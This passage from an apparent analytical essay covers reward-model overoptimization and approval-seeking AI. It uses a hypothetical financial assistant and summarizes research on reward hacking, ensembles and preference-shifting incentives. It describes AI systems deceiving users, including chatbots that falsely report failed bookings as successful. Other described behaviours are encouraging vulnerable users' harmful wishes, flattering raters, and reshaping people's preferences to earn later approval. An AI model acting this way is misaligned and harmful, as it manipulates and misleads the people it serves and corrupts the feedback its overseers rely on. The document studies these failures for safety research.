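More comparisons reduce s, which helps a great deal because the effect of search grows so slowly. Under the assumptions of the first table, halving s cancels the effect of enlarging the search from 100 plans to about two million. But if the errors behave like ordinary sampling noise, halving s takes about four times as many comparisons. The new comparisons must also cover the plans that the search finds. Another thousand judgements about savings accounts would do little to improve the model's rating of a plan to sell the house.

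In adversarial training, developers look for plans that the model overrates, obtain correct judgements of them, add these to the training examples and train again. For example, Joan might see the house plan and reject it, and training on her rejection could lower the model's ratings of similar plans.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *HARVE*. They assembled 1,203 pairs of answers, each with a good answer and a "hacked" one that imitates it but contains a specific flaw. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York lawyers drafted or revised the good answers. A language model then rewrote each one with a planted flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. The rest came from an existing general benchmark.

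Eight publicly available reward models rated the good answer higher in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of the test pairs, but some did much worse on particular flaws. When the hacked answer had lost its caveats, one model with 3 billion parameters rated the good answer higher in only 21 per cent of pairs, so it usually favoured the hacked one. Larger models were not always more accurate. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, averaged 79.9 per cent, below one model with 3 billion and another with 8 billion.

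Liu and colleagues then trained each model further on a mixture of ordinary comparisons and about 157 of the hacked pairs. With five ordinary comparisons to each hacked one, accuracy rose by 1.8 to 16.6 percentage points on the models' weakest professional categories and by 0.3 to 6.2 points on all other categories.

Their own method edits the model instead of retraining it. A reward model of this type turns each answer into a long list of numbers and scores it with a weighted sum of them. For each weak category, they found the answers that had fooled the model and calculated the average direction in which those answers' lists differed from the lists for the good answers. They then removed that direction from the weights used in the sum. This raised accuracy on the weak categories by 15.2 to 36.4 points. Accuracy on the other categories changed by between -1.9 and +4.4 points.

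Both repairs therefore worked mainly on the flaws that Liu and colleagues had already identified. Further training may have brought only modest gains because there were few hacked pairs, and a large, continuing programme could do better. But accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is weak evidence of how the repaired model will perform in the next search, which will favour whatever flaws the model still rewards.

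### Ensembles and the errors their members share

An ensemble rates each plan with several separately trained models. If their errors are unrelated, a plan that one model overrates by accident will get more sensible ratings from the others.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the ratings. The first takes the mean and the second takes the lowest. The third takes the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

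$$\text{rating} = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance of the members' ratings}$$

Suppose five models rate the plan to sell Joan's house 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2, while all five rate an ordinary plan 7. The house plan wins if the ensemble uses the mean rating (7.6 against 7) and loses if it uses the lowest (2 against 7). It also loses if the ensemble penalises variance with λ = 0.5, because its variance of 7.84 lowers its score to 3.7. One accurate model is enough to stop the house plan under either of these cautious rules. If all five models rate it 9, it wins under all three rules.

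Coste and colleagues used a design like Gao's, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five much smaller reward models. Because human judges often disagree, they also repeated the experiments with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, with or without flipped labels. The plain mean overoptimized when labels were flipped. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with flipped ones.

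Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original generator. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They compared ensembles of reward models built from different language models with ensembles that needed less compute, whose members were built from the same language model and differed only in their later training. For Reddit summaries, they used a larger reward model to judge how often the best of 64 summaries beat an ordinary one. It won 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble built from one language model and 90 per cent with an ensemble built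 from different language models.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for errors that every member of the ensemble shared. In the training data for a helpful assistant, about 8 per cent of responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half were. Summaries doubled in length, although raters had preferred summaries only slightly longer. A third system, rewarded for factual consistency, learned to write short summaries that left out numbers. All the members rewarded these patterns, so averaging could not remove them. The researchers suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well when two responses are hard to tell apart, but underestimate it for responses far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

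The variance of the mean rating shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose each of k members has errors with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two members have correlation r. The variance of the sum contains k terms of s² and k(k − 1) terms of rs². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean:

$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

Adding members shrinks only the second term. With r = 0.25 and k = 4, the variance is s²(0.25 + 0.1875) = 0.4375s², so the standard deviation is 0.66s. The standard deviation cannot fall below 0.5s at this r, however many members the designers add. Four members with unrelated errors would reach 0.5s.

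| Rating | Standard deviation | Winner's expected error, 10,000 plans | Winner's expected error, 1,000,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | s | 3.9s | 4.9s |
| Four members, r = 0.25 | 0.66s | 2.5s | 3.2s |
| Unlimited members, r = 0.25 | 0.5s | 1.9s | 2.4s |

When an ensemble of four such models rates a million plans, the error in the winning plan's rating is about as large as when a single model rates a thousand. Larger ensembles reduce this error only a little further.

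Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, extend this arithmetic to search. They split each member's error into a part shared by all members and a part specific to that member. Only the specific part shrinks with averaging or shows up as disagreement between members. For errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, they prove that the top-rated candidate's expected overrating is at most √(2v ln K), plus any constant offset, where v bounds the spread of the mean error and K is the number of candidates.

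They also prove that the members' ratings alone cannot reveal a shared error. Suppose four models all give the house plan a 9. Joan might give it a 9 too, or she might give it a 2, in which case all four models are 7 points too high. The models' ratings are the same in both cases, so only evidence from outside the ensemble can distinguish them.

In one of their measurements with real models, a panel of four reduced the variance only as much as about 1.5 independent models would. In the formula above, that corresponds to an r of about 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.82s. Adding more members could not reduce the standard deviation below about 0.75s. The true correlation may be lower, because they used another learned model to measure quality, and they prove that random errors in that measure look exactly like errors the panel shares.

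A second test used school mathematics problems with exact answers. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and five reward models rated them. About 3 per cent of the solutions were correct. Across 120 test problems, the solution with the highest mean rating was correct 10 per cent of the time, while a perfect judge would have found a correct one about 37 per cent of the time. Panels of five chose a correct solution more often than single members did, by an average of 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.8), and overrated the solution they chose by less. Taking the lowest rating, penalising disagreement and weighting members by their correlations all did about as well as the plain mean. The margins might differ if the language model's solutions were correct more often.

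### Penalties for uncertainty

The variance penalty lowers a plan's score according to the model's uncertainty about it. The most common alternative penalizes distance from the original generator, on the assumption that ratings become less reliable further away. In Gao's experiments, the distance penalty worked like stopping the search early. It limited the damage, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty.

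Dai and colleagues instead try to keep the search within what the reward model's training data support. Their method assigns the lowest possible value to any continuation that the data do not support and leaves other values unchanged. In theory, the search then improves steadily until it finds the best supported response, but it cannot find a good unsupported one. If Joan would have been delighted by an arrangement unlike any in her 400 comparisons, this rule would exclude it along with the ruinous ones.

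Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimate doubt from a single reward model. During reinforcement learning, a response that scores above the average of its group becomes more likely and one that scores below it becomes less likely. Ono and colleagues calculate how far the model's final weights would have to move before a response crossed that average. Call this distance Δ. The training step for the response is then multiplied by

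$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta}$$

where ε sets the degree of caution. A response that stays on the same side under large changes keeps almost its full influence. If a small change would move it across, it loses its influence or even counts in the opposite direction.

They compared this with other repairs by measuring how often a gold model preferred the trained system's response to one written by a person.

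| Method | Summaries, 1-billion-parameter system | Summaries, 1.5-billion-parameter system | General instructions, 1.5-billion-parameter system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| No protection | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Three-member ensemble with variance penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| Staying within the training data (Dai and colleagues) | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% |
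| Discounting fragile ratings (Ono and colleagues) | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

On general instructions, unprotected training made the system worse than it was before, a clear case of overoptimization. None of the repairs was reliably best. The ensemble did very badly in the first column. Its members were smaller than the other reward models to keep the total size comparable, but Ono and colleagues report that larger members did not help in that column. Dai's method had the best result in the middle column but did worse than the untrained system in the last.

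The discounting method failed to prevent a collapse when the ordinary penalty on distance was very small, and its advantage narrowed as preference data grew. Even where it worked, the reward model agreed with the gold model on only about 60 per cent of comparisons during training. Ono and colleagues also chose the settings for every method by checking which gave the best gold score. A developer who has only the approval model cannot do that, so all the results with protection may somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice.

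Combining models into one has not removed the problem either. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copied parts of an instruction-following language model into eight "experts", trained them on preference data, and then averaged their weights into a single reward model. On one small language model, this generally gave higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models, but the gold score still declined after its peak. The gold model had also trained on the same human comparisons as the models under test, so any error they had all learned from that data would have counted as correct. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this effect directly when an evaluator that had not trained on the preference data detected more overoptimization than one that had.

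### How far misrating can be reduced

The repairs reduce misrating, and their effects can add up. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped after enlarging the reward models and the training set. Nearly all of this evidence comes from systems with at most a few billion parameters and from gold models used in place of people. Larger approval models will probably make smaller errors, since peak gold scores rose smoothly with size in Gao's experiments. But larger systems can also search more widely, and none of these results establishes a search size that is safe for every kind of plan.

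The remaining errors are mostly ones that every model in the ensemble makes, because disagreement between the models does not reveal them. Finding them requires a judgement from outside the models. Afrin and Shihab tried to use such judgements to set a guaranteed limit on the winner's error. With 80 pairs of solutions to check, the limit was too loose to exclude anything, and they estimate that a useful one would have required about 100,000 pairs.

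Joan can provide an outside judgement with much less effort if she reviews only the top-rated plans. When the target is her present approval, she can read an accurate description of the top-rated plan before the assistant acts and say what she thinks of it. Her answer exposes a rating error no matter how many models made it. But if the target is her later approval, and the model correctly predicts that she will approve of a plan after it changes what she approves of, there is no such error to expose.

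In the invented example with a million drafts, the approval model rates about 33 unusual plans above the best familiar one. Joan would have to turn down all of them before she reached a plan that deserves a 5. Retraining after each refusal should shorten the list if the unusual plans resemble one another, since rejecting one house sale would lower the ratings of the rest, but if the plans are unrelated, each refusal removes only one.

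## When the prediction is right because the plan changes the person

Suppose the assistant chooses plans by the rating Joan will give in December, and predicts that rating perfectly. The odd plan now gets its correct rating of 2, so the assistant rejects it, but the reshaping plan still beats the honest one by 9 to 7.

Whether a search finds such a plan depends on how easily the system can change the person and whether the later approval makes up for the disapproval along the way. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model in which both can be calculated.

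### A decision problem in which the person can change

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, which has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T that gives the chance of each next state after an action, and a reward function R that scores each step. For Joan's assistant, a state might be her account balances and an action might be paying off the loan. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function never changes, so the same payment in the same circumstances earns the same score in January and in December, whatever has happened to Joan in between.

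Carroll and colleagues replace this single reward function with one for each of the person's cognitive states, and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

Θ is the set of cognitive states that the person can reach. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. The transition function now covers the person as well as the world:

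$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The model gives the probability of each combination of next world state and next cognitive state, given the current states and the action. A letter about failing banks may change Joan's cognitive state, θ, without changing any of her bank balances. An algorithm that maximises reward in this model treats her opinions like her balances, as something its actions can change.

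Carroll and colleagues informally define the scores R_θ as the output of the best available reward-learning method, applied to the person in that state. Such methods pick up hunger, mood and mistaken beliefs along with lasting preferences, so the scores need not express anyone's deepest values. The researchers think that a change of belief or a full stomach should generally not count as a change in someone's reward function, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate such changes in practice. The same symbols can therefore describe Joan after the assistant has frightened her or after she has learned an unwelcome fact.

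Joan's opinions would also drift over a year without any assistant, so Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a policy of doing nothing. A policy influences the person if their cognitive states develop differently from how they would under inaction. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person. The definition includes side effects, so the system need not aim at changing anyone. It also depends on "doing nothing" having a clear meaning, which can be hard to establish. For example, if an assistant already pays Joan's bills, stopping would affect her too.

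### Monthly ratings and a verdict in December

A DR-MDP leaves open which cognitive state should score each step. Let H be the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. Under the real-time reward objective, the person scores each step as they are at that step:

$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Under the final reward objective, the person scores every step as they are at the end:

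$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

For Joan, real-time reward would be the sum of twelve monthly ratings, and final reward would be her December verdict on the whole year. Suppose she rates the honest plan 7 every month, totalling 84. She rates the reshaping plan 1 each month until the stories work, and 9 from then on. If they work after two months, the reshaping plan wins with 92. After three months it ties at 84, and after four it loses with 76. Over two years, the assistant could spend five months frightening her and the reshaping plan would still score higher. If only her December verdict counts, each month of the reshaping plan scores 9, so it wins by 108 to 84 even if the stories take until autumn to work.

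The example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, has the same structure. Showing him conspiracy theories puts him in the influenced state, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues give the scores for doing nothing, using a personal trainer example that they describe as mathematically identical.

| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows him conspiracy theories |
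|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Only the first showing finds Bob in his original state. The totals for the two simplest policies are as follows.

| Steps | Never show (either objective) | Always show, real-time reward | Always show, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

With real-time reward, influence loses over one or two steps and wins at every longer horizon. In general, suppose that influence costs c points in the first step and earns b points in each later step, while doing nothing earns a points per step. If b is larger than a, influence wins when

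$$H > \frac{b + c}{b - a}$$

The threshold for Bob is 200/90, or about 2.2 steps. If the influenced Bob scored each showing at only 20 instead of 100, the threshold would be 12, and influence would score higher from the thirteenth step. A weaker effect on the person therefore delays the point at which influence scores higher, but does not remove it as long as b stays above a.

Final reward has no such delay, because it never counts Bob's original objection. Even with a single step, showing him a conspiracy theory scores 100 and doing nothing scores 10. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider final reward the more dangerous of the two objectives.

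This happens even though their model gives the system the correct reward function for every state Bob can be in and the correct probabilities of moving him between states.

### Could the person object more strongly?

One might object that Bob minds the influence more than his scores reflect. If he knew that the system would run for ten steps, he could score the first showing below −800, and influencing him would no longer be worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues answer that the influenced Bob could then score the later showings even higher. Each version of Bob would keep making his scores more extreme to outweigh the other's, with no natural place to stop.

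Joan does not even have this option. On a scale from 0 to 10, her strongest protest in January is a 0, which gives the assistant only ten points fewer than a perfect month would. When a system adds up bounded ratings, a long enough period of contentment can always outweigh a short protest.

Real-time reward can also favour a change that the person rejects both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues construct a case with two actions, influencing the person or leaving them alone. In the original state, the person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In the influenced state, the scores are 25 and 20, so both versions of the person prefer to be left alone. Over ten steps, though, leaving them alone earns 50 points, while influencing them nine times and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185.

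The influence makes the person rate everything more generously. An assistant could exploit this by constantly complimenting Joan to put her in a good mood, even if she finds the compliments tiresome throughout. She never comes to prefer the plan to its alternatives, so a search for plans that people learn to prefer would miss it.

The example works only if a point from the original person is worth the same as a point from the influenced one. Real-time reward depends on this being true whenever it adds the two together. Carroll and colleagues think the assumption is contestable and that the system should respect a verdict both versions of the person agree on.

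### Theorem 1 and its limits

Bob's case shows that an incentive to influence can arise. Carroll and colleagues also prove that it must arise in one class of problems once the horizon is long enough. Their Theorem 1 covers finite problems with exactly two reward functions and deterministic outcomes for each action. In these problems, the person starts in the original state, the system can reach a point where an action changes them, and they can never change back.

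The theorem compares long-run averages. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns over an endless run starting from world state s and cognitive state θ. Write s₀ and θ₀ for the starting states, and s′ and θ′ for the states just after the influence. If some policy π satisfies

$$\bar{r}(\pi, s', \theta') - \max_{\pi_0} \bar{r}(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) > \varepsilon$$

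for a positive number ε, where π₀ ranges over the policies that never influence the person, then real-time reward creates an incentive to influence at every sufficiently long horizon.

The proof works because a one-time loss does not affect a long-run average. Suppose that changing the person loses 200 points of approval and afterwards gains half a point more per step than the best alternative. The system makes up the loss after 400 steps, and from then on every policy that leaves the person alone does worse than one that changes them. With a gain of a hundredth of a point per step, this would take 20,000 steps, but the conclusion would be the same.

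The lasting difference in averages is essential. In another of their examples, influence earns 1 point at every step, while leaving the person alone earns a fraction of a point at first and then alternates between 2 and 0. The long-run averages are equal, and however far ahead the system plans, influence is best at every odd horizon and second best at every even one.

The theorem does not cover Bob, because he returns to his original state whenever the system does nothing. The incentive in his case follows from the direct calculation. The theorem does not cover Joan either, because she has more than two possible frames of mind, a story that frightens her on Monday may bore her on Tuesday, and her grandson may change her mind. The theorem gives no general figure for how long the horizon must be, and it does not cover final reward.

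People who can recover can still be at risk. If Joan's fear fades, the assistant has to keep sending stories, so influencing her takes more effort but may still earn more reward than leaving her alone. The theorem also concerns the best policy, while real training finds policies that are merely good, and may never find an elaborate scheme that earns its reward after 400 steps.

### Which training methods reward later approval

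Carroll and colleagues match common training methods to these objectives, and are most confident about recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning. Each click reflects the user's state at that moment, so the sum of clicks approximates real-time reward. If a month of angry political videos turns an occasional viewer into a constant one, the later clicks count in full. The researchers note, however, that it is still an open question whether recommenders now in use have discovered harmful long-term strategies like this.

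They compare reinforcement learning from human feedback to final reward. In the 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games, people judged a clip after watching it. With language models, raters compare responses after reading them. In both cases, the material has already affected the person by the time they judge it. A response that flatters the rater, sounds authoritative or leaves out an awkward fact can improve its score by influencing the rater before they give it.

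This comparison requires treating each word or part of a word as a step that may shift the rater's opinion of the response, and assuming that raters return to the same starting state before every new response. Carroll and colleagues concede that this is "somewhat stretching the interpretation of preference changes". Their overview also lists the same method under a second objective, which looks only one step ahead, because one can equally treat a whole response as a single action.

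The correspondences also depend on three assumptions. The system's record of the interaction must reveal the person's cognitive state, different people in the same state must react in the same way, and training must cover the states in which users will later arrive. If these fail, the learned reward mixes the reactions of many people in different states and matches neither formula. Carroll and colleagues expect that this mixture would also create incentives to influence people, but that these would be harder to analyse.

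It also matters who rates the conversations. If a paid rater scores Joan's conversations, the assistant has a reason to please the rater, and frightening Joan helps only if the rater approves of the result. If Joan scores them herself, she is both the judge and the person the assistant can influence every day. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways of collecting such scores. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every message resembles real-time reward, while a single rating at the end of a conversation resembles final reward.

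### Experiments with simulated users

The earliest experimental evidence came from simulated recommender systems. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites two such studies, by Carroll and others in 2022 and by Kasirzadeh and Evans in 2023, in which maximising user feedback gave systems an incentive to influence people in harmful ways. In the 2022 study, the simulated users' preferences changed over time, and the researchers inferred both the preferences and how they changed from the users' histories. Simulated users like these do change, but only because their designers gave them preferences that recommendations can shift. The result shows that an algorithm can exploit this kind of weakness, but not whether real viewers have it to the same degree.

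Williams and colleagues moved the test to chatbots, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests. In each round the chatbot talked to simulated users, and another language model predicted how favourably each user would rate the replies. The researchers then trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. The conversations began from about 128,000 different situations and lasted one or two exchanges each.

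The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, in four kinds of conversation that differ in what happened to the user.

| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned to do | Effect on the simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish the user already had | Encourage drinking, theft or violence | No change in wishes needed |
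| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip | Misled |
| Advice on a first risky act | A pleasant experience after acting | Leave out the drawbacks and urge the user on | Persuaded to act, then pleased |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with extreme views | No change in views needed |

In the booking conversations, the user could not see that the booking tool had returned an error. A user who later arrives at the airport without a ticket will withdraw the good rating, so the system has misled the user without changing them.

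The risky-act conversations come closest to the reshaping plan. A user who was unsure about, say, gambling tried it on the chatbot's advice, enjoyed it, and then rated the chatbot more highly. But the chatbot learned this route to approval in a simulation that the researchers had designed so that harmful actions led to good experiences, a set-up they call unrealistic.

In the therapy-like and political conversations, the users already wanted the reply that the chatbot learned to give. A user who longs for a drink and asks for encouragement would probably have approved of a chatbot that gives it, even if someone had accurately described the chatbot to them beforehand. The approval shift would then be near zero, and the harm comes from treating the user's approval as the goal when it is a bad guide to their interests.

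Williams and colleagues make much the same distinction in an appendix. They use "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting manipulation, such as changing a user's preferences or values. They call their own results by the milder term "feedback gaming" because the chatbot seemed to exploit a flaw in the users' ratings more than it changed the users. They add that one could also describe the behaviour mathematically as a change in the reward function, as Carroll and colleagues do in some of their examples.

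Their best-known finding comes from another version of the therapy-like setting, in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. The researchers gave these users backgrounds that suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, and gave the others backgrounds that suggested independence. Even when just 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while it behaved well with everyone else. It still targeted them when the researchers left their gullibility out of the descriptions.

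One would expect this from maximising an accurate prediction. Independent users reward good advice and vulnerable ones reward encouragement, so the chatbot gets the highest total reward by giving each group what it rewards. An average over all users would barely reveal the problem. After training with 2 per cent vulnerable users, the chatbot scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

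The researchers also tried to remove the behaviour during training. Adding examples of safe conduct helped little in the therapy-like setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to discard harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of their trips, for example by asking if they were sure about New York in this weather. Such remarks are harder to identify as manipulation because a good adviser might make them honestly.

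The experiment provides limited evidence about changed people. All its users were simulated, and each had at most two exchanges in which to change. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to produce more harm than the shorter conversations did. The experiment therefore did not test the long horizons on which Theorem 1 depends. The models are also small and now old, although the same behaviours appeared in several Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

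Williams and colleagues defend the simulation by arguing that only a small minority of real users need to give ratings of this kind. This is a good defence of the finding about targeting, because it doesn't depend on what most people are like. It is a weaker defence of the result for conversations about risky acts, which depends on how an experience changes a person's later judgement.

With simulated users, a researcher can run a fresh copy of the same user from the same starting description, tell it accurately what the chatbot is going to do, and ask for a rating. Nobody did this here. The rating would be the simulated user's present approval. It should be low in the booking conversations and high in the political ones. In the risky-act conversations, it would show how much of the final approval came from the chatbot's influence. The procedure takes one more language model call per conversation.

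### How far AI systems can change real people

An incentive to influence people does little harm if the system cannot influence anyone. The strongest recent evidence on whether AI systems can comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for which a team including the UK AI Security Institute ran four preregistered experiments. The researchers published their plans beforehand and collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. AI systems competed with ordinary people, professional canvassers, debaters from world championships and the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament.

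The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised live for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In a follow-up, the experts still lost despite having a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments. They matched the AI only when the experimenters restricted it to human speed and message lengths, which suggests that its advantage came from producing more information quickly.

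In DR-MDP terms, these experiments measure how strongly a conversation can change θ. They don't test whether training on approval leads a system to use that ability, because the systems were there to persuade. A change of opinion on an issue is also not the same as approval of the system that caused it. Someone may adopt a new view of taxation and still resent that an AI argued them into it.

It can also be hard to tell whether the system informed the person or misled them. If it gave them true and relevant facts, their change of opinion resembles Joan's when she learned that her adviser had overcharged her. If the claims were false, the person was misled. If the claims were true but the system selected them to create a false impression, the person may misjudge the balance of evidence without believing any false claim. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to check the claims,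 correct any false or one-sided impression, and ask for the person's opinion again.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the process of manipulation separately from its results. Its measures include propensity, which is how far the model uses manipulative methods, and efficacy, which is the effect on participants' beliefs and behaviour, including decisions with real stakes. The researchers ran experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and examined whether particular manipulative cues went together with particular outcomes.

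Separating the two measures is useful because either alone can mislead. A model may use a manipulative trick that has no effect, or it may change people's minds by honest means. For an approval model, how people rate the model for having influenced them also matters. A plan search that aims at Joan's later approval would reject a plan that manipulates her successfully but earns a 2 for it, because the search favours whatever manipulation people end up liking.

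It also favours manipulation that fits the individual. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalised models but warns that a model that knows a user's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could choose the arguments and framings the user is least able to resist. The paper uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a user's wishes gradually shift towards the system's objectives, which then look like the user's own wishes. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it agrees with how the chatbot in the simulated therapy conversations picked out its 2 per cent. Williams and colleagues make the related point that a model usually knows nothing about paid raters and so cannot target them individually.

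Joan's assistant is in a stronger position than any persuader in these studies. It has her bank records, a year of daily contact and some control over what she reads. The knowledge that lets it predict her approval accurately would also help it change her.

### Telling a changed person from a misled one

A person can come to give a later rating of 9 in several ways. Asking them beforehand and again after they have heard an accurate account can distinguish these, but only if both are done.

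| What happened | Accurate description beforehand | After living with the plan | After an accurate account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person liked the plan all along | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| The plan misled the person | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| The plan changed the person | 1 | 9 | 9 |

The studies in which real people rated chatbots fill in only parts of this table. Liang and colleagues' shoppers gave the two later ratings but none beforehand. The drop between those two ratings is consistent with the shoppers having been misled. Cheng and colleagues had only the middle rating, as did Sharma and colleagues in their study of Claude's users.

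A rating that stays at 9 after Joan hears the accurate account can still mislead the researcher. The reshaping plan teaches Joan to trust only the assistant. If her bank tells her what the assistant has been doing, she may keep her rating at 9 because she does not believe the bank. Her preferences could be the same as in January, while her distrust keeps her from correcting a false belief. The researcher therefore has to ask what she now believes as well as how she rates the plan, and may need someone she still trusts to give her the account.

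The comparison also needs people who never used the assistant, because Joan might have grown wary of her bank over the year just from the news. Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to what would have happened if the system had not acted. In an experiment, that means randomly assigning people to use the assistant or go without it. Suppose both groups read an accurate description of the reshaping plan in January and rate it 1. In December the users rate it 9, and they still do after reading an account that they understand and believe. The others read the same account and still rate the plan 1. The assistant then caused the 8-point difference, and a model that predicted the 9 was right.

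## Why repairs to the model leave the second failure in place

When a model correctly predicts that Joan will give the reshaping plan a 9, there is no error for more data or an ensemble to remove. The argument that such repairs cannot stop the plan has three premises:

1. More data, adversarial training and ensembles bring a model's ratings closer to its prediction target.
2. The prediction target is later approval.
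3. A successful reshaping plan really does have high later approval.

If all three hold, the repairs leave an accurate high rating unchanged and raise one that was too low. Suppose a plan will lift Joan's approval from 5 to 9, but a crude model predicts 5 because it doesn't capture how she reacts to alarming news. The error keeps this plan below an honest plan rated 7. A better model predicts 9, which puts the plan above the honest one.

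Suppose every rating is within δ points of later approval. If one plan's later approval exceeds another's by more than 2δ, the model always ranks it higher. The reshaping plan's later approval is 2 points higher than the honest plan's, so once every error is smaller than one point, the search is certain to rank the reshaping plan above the honest one.

With larger errors, the outcome depends on chance. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation s, the difference between two of them has standard deviation s√2. A plan whose later approval exceeds the honest plan's by g points then gets the higher rating with probability

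$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is again the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x. For the reshaping plan g is 2, and for the odd plan, which Joan gives a 2 before and after, it is −5.

| Standard deviation of errors | Odd plan outranks the honest one | Reshaping plan outranks the honest one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 64% |
| 2 | 4% | 76% |
| 1 | 0.02% | 92% |
| 0.5 | practically 0% | 99.8% |

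The same improvement that eliminates the odd plan makes the reshaping plan almost certain to beat the honest one.

### Four models rate the three plans

An ensemble shows the same effect. Suppose four separately trained models, all aimed at later approval, rate Joan's three plans.

| Plan | Present approval | Later approval | Four ratings | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7 | 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 |
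| Odd | 2 | 2 | 10, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Reshaping | 1 | 9 | 9, 9, 8, 10 | 9 | 8 |

Used on its own, the first model would select the odd plan. Choosing by the mean or the lowest rating selects the reshaping plan, which Joan now likes even less than the odd plan. Penalising disagreement gives the same result. The variance of the ratings is 12.5 for the odd plan and 0.5 for the reshaping plan, so with λ = 0.5 their scores are −2.25 and 8.75, compared with 7 for the honest plan.

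Developers who judge the ensemble by Joan's December ratings would call it a great success. She ends the year at 2 with the first model and at 9 with the ensemble. Across the three plans, the average gap between rating and later approval falls from 2.7 points to 0.7. The ensemble did remove a misrating, but none of these figures depends on what Joan would have said in January.

Evidence from outside the ensemble can expose an error that all its members share, but December ratings cannot do so here because they match the prediction.

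If the designers instead trained the fourth model on Joan's January answers to accurate descriptions, it would rate the reshaping plan 1. That would make the lowest rating 1 and the mean 6.75, so the honest plan would win under either rule, though only narrowly under the mean. The protection comes from giving one model a different target, and adding more models with the old target would dilute it.

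### What corrected examples teach

Adversarial training depends on correct judgements of the plans the model overrates. If the target is later approval, the correct judgement of the reshaping plan is Joan's 9 in December. The plan therefore enters the training data as a success, and similar plans add another success for each further person they win over.

Developers could label such plans as bad themselves, but Demski (2018) explains in *Stable Pointers to Value II* why this kind of correction has limits. He imagines teaching a system to build bridges by showing it labelled examples. If the system classifies what its camera shows, it can score well by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. Developers can add that trick to the data as a negative example, but they cannot think of every trick in advance, and the rest of the system may keep learning while the classifier stays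 the same.

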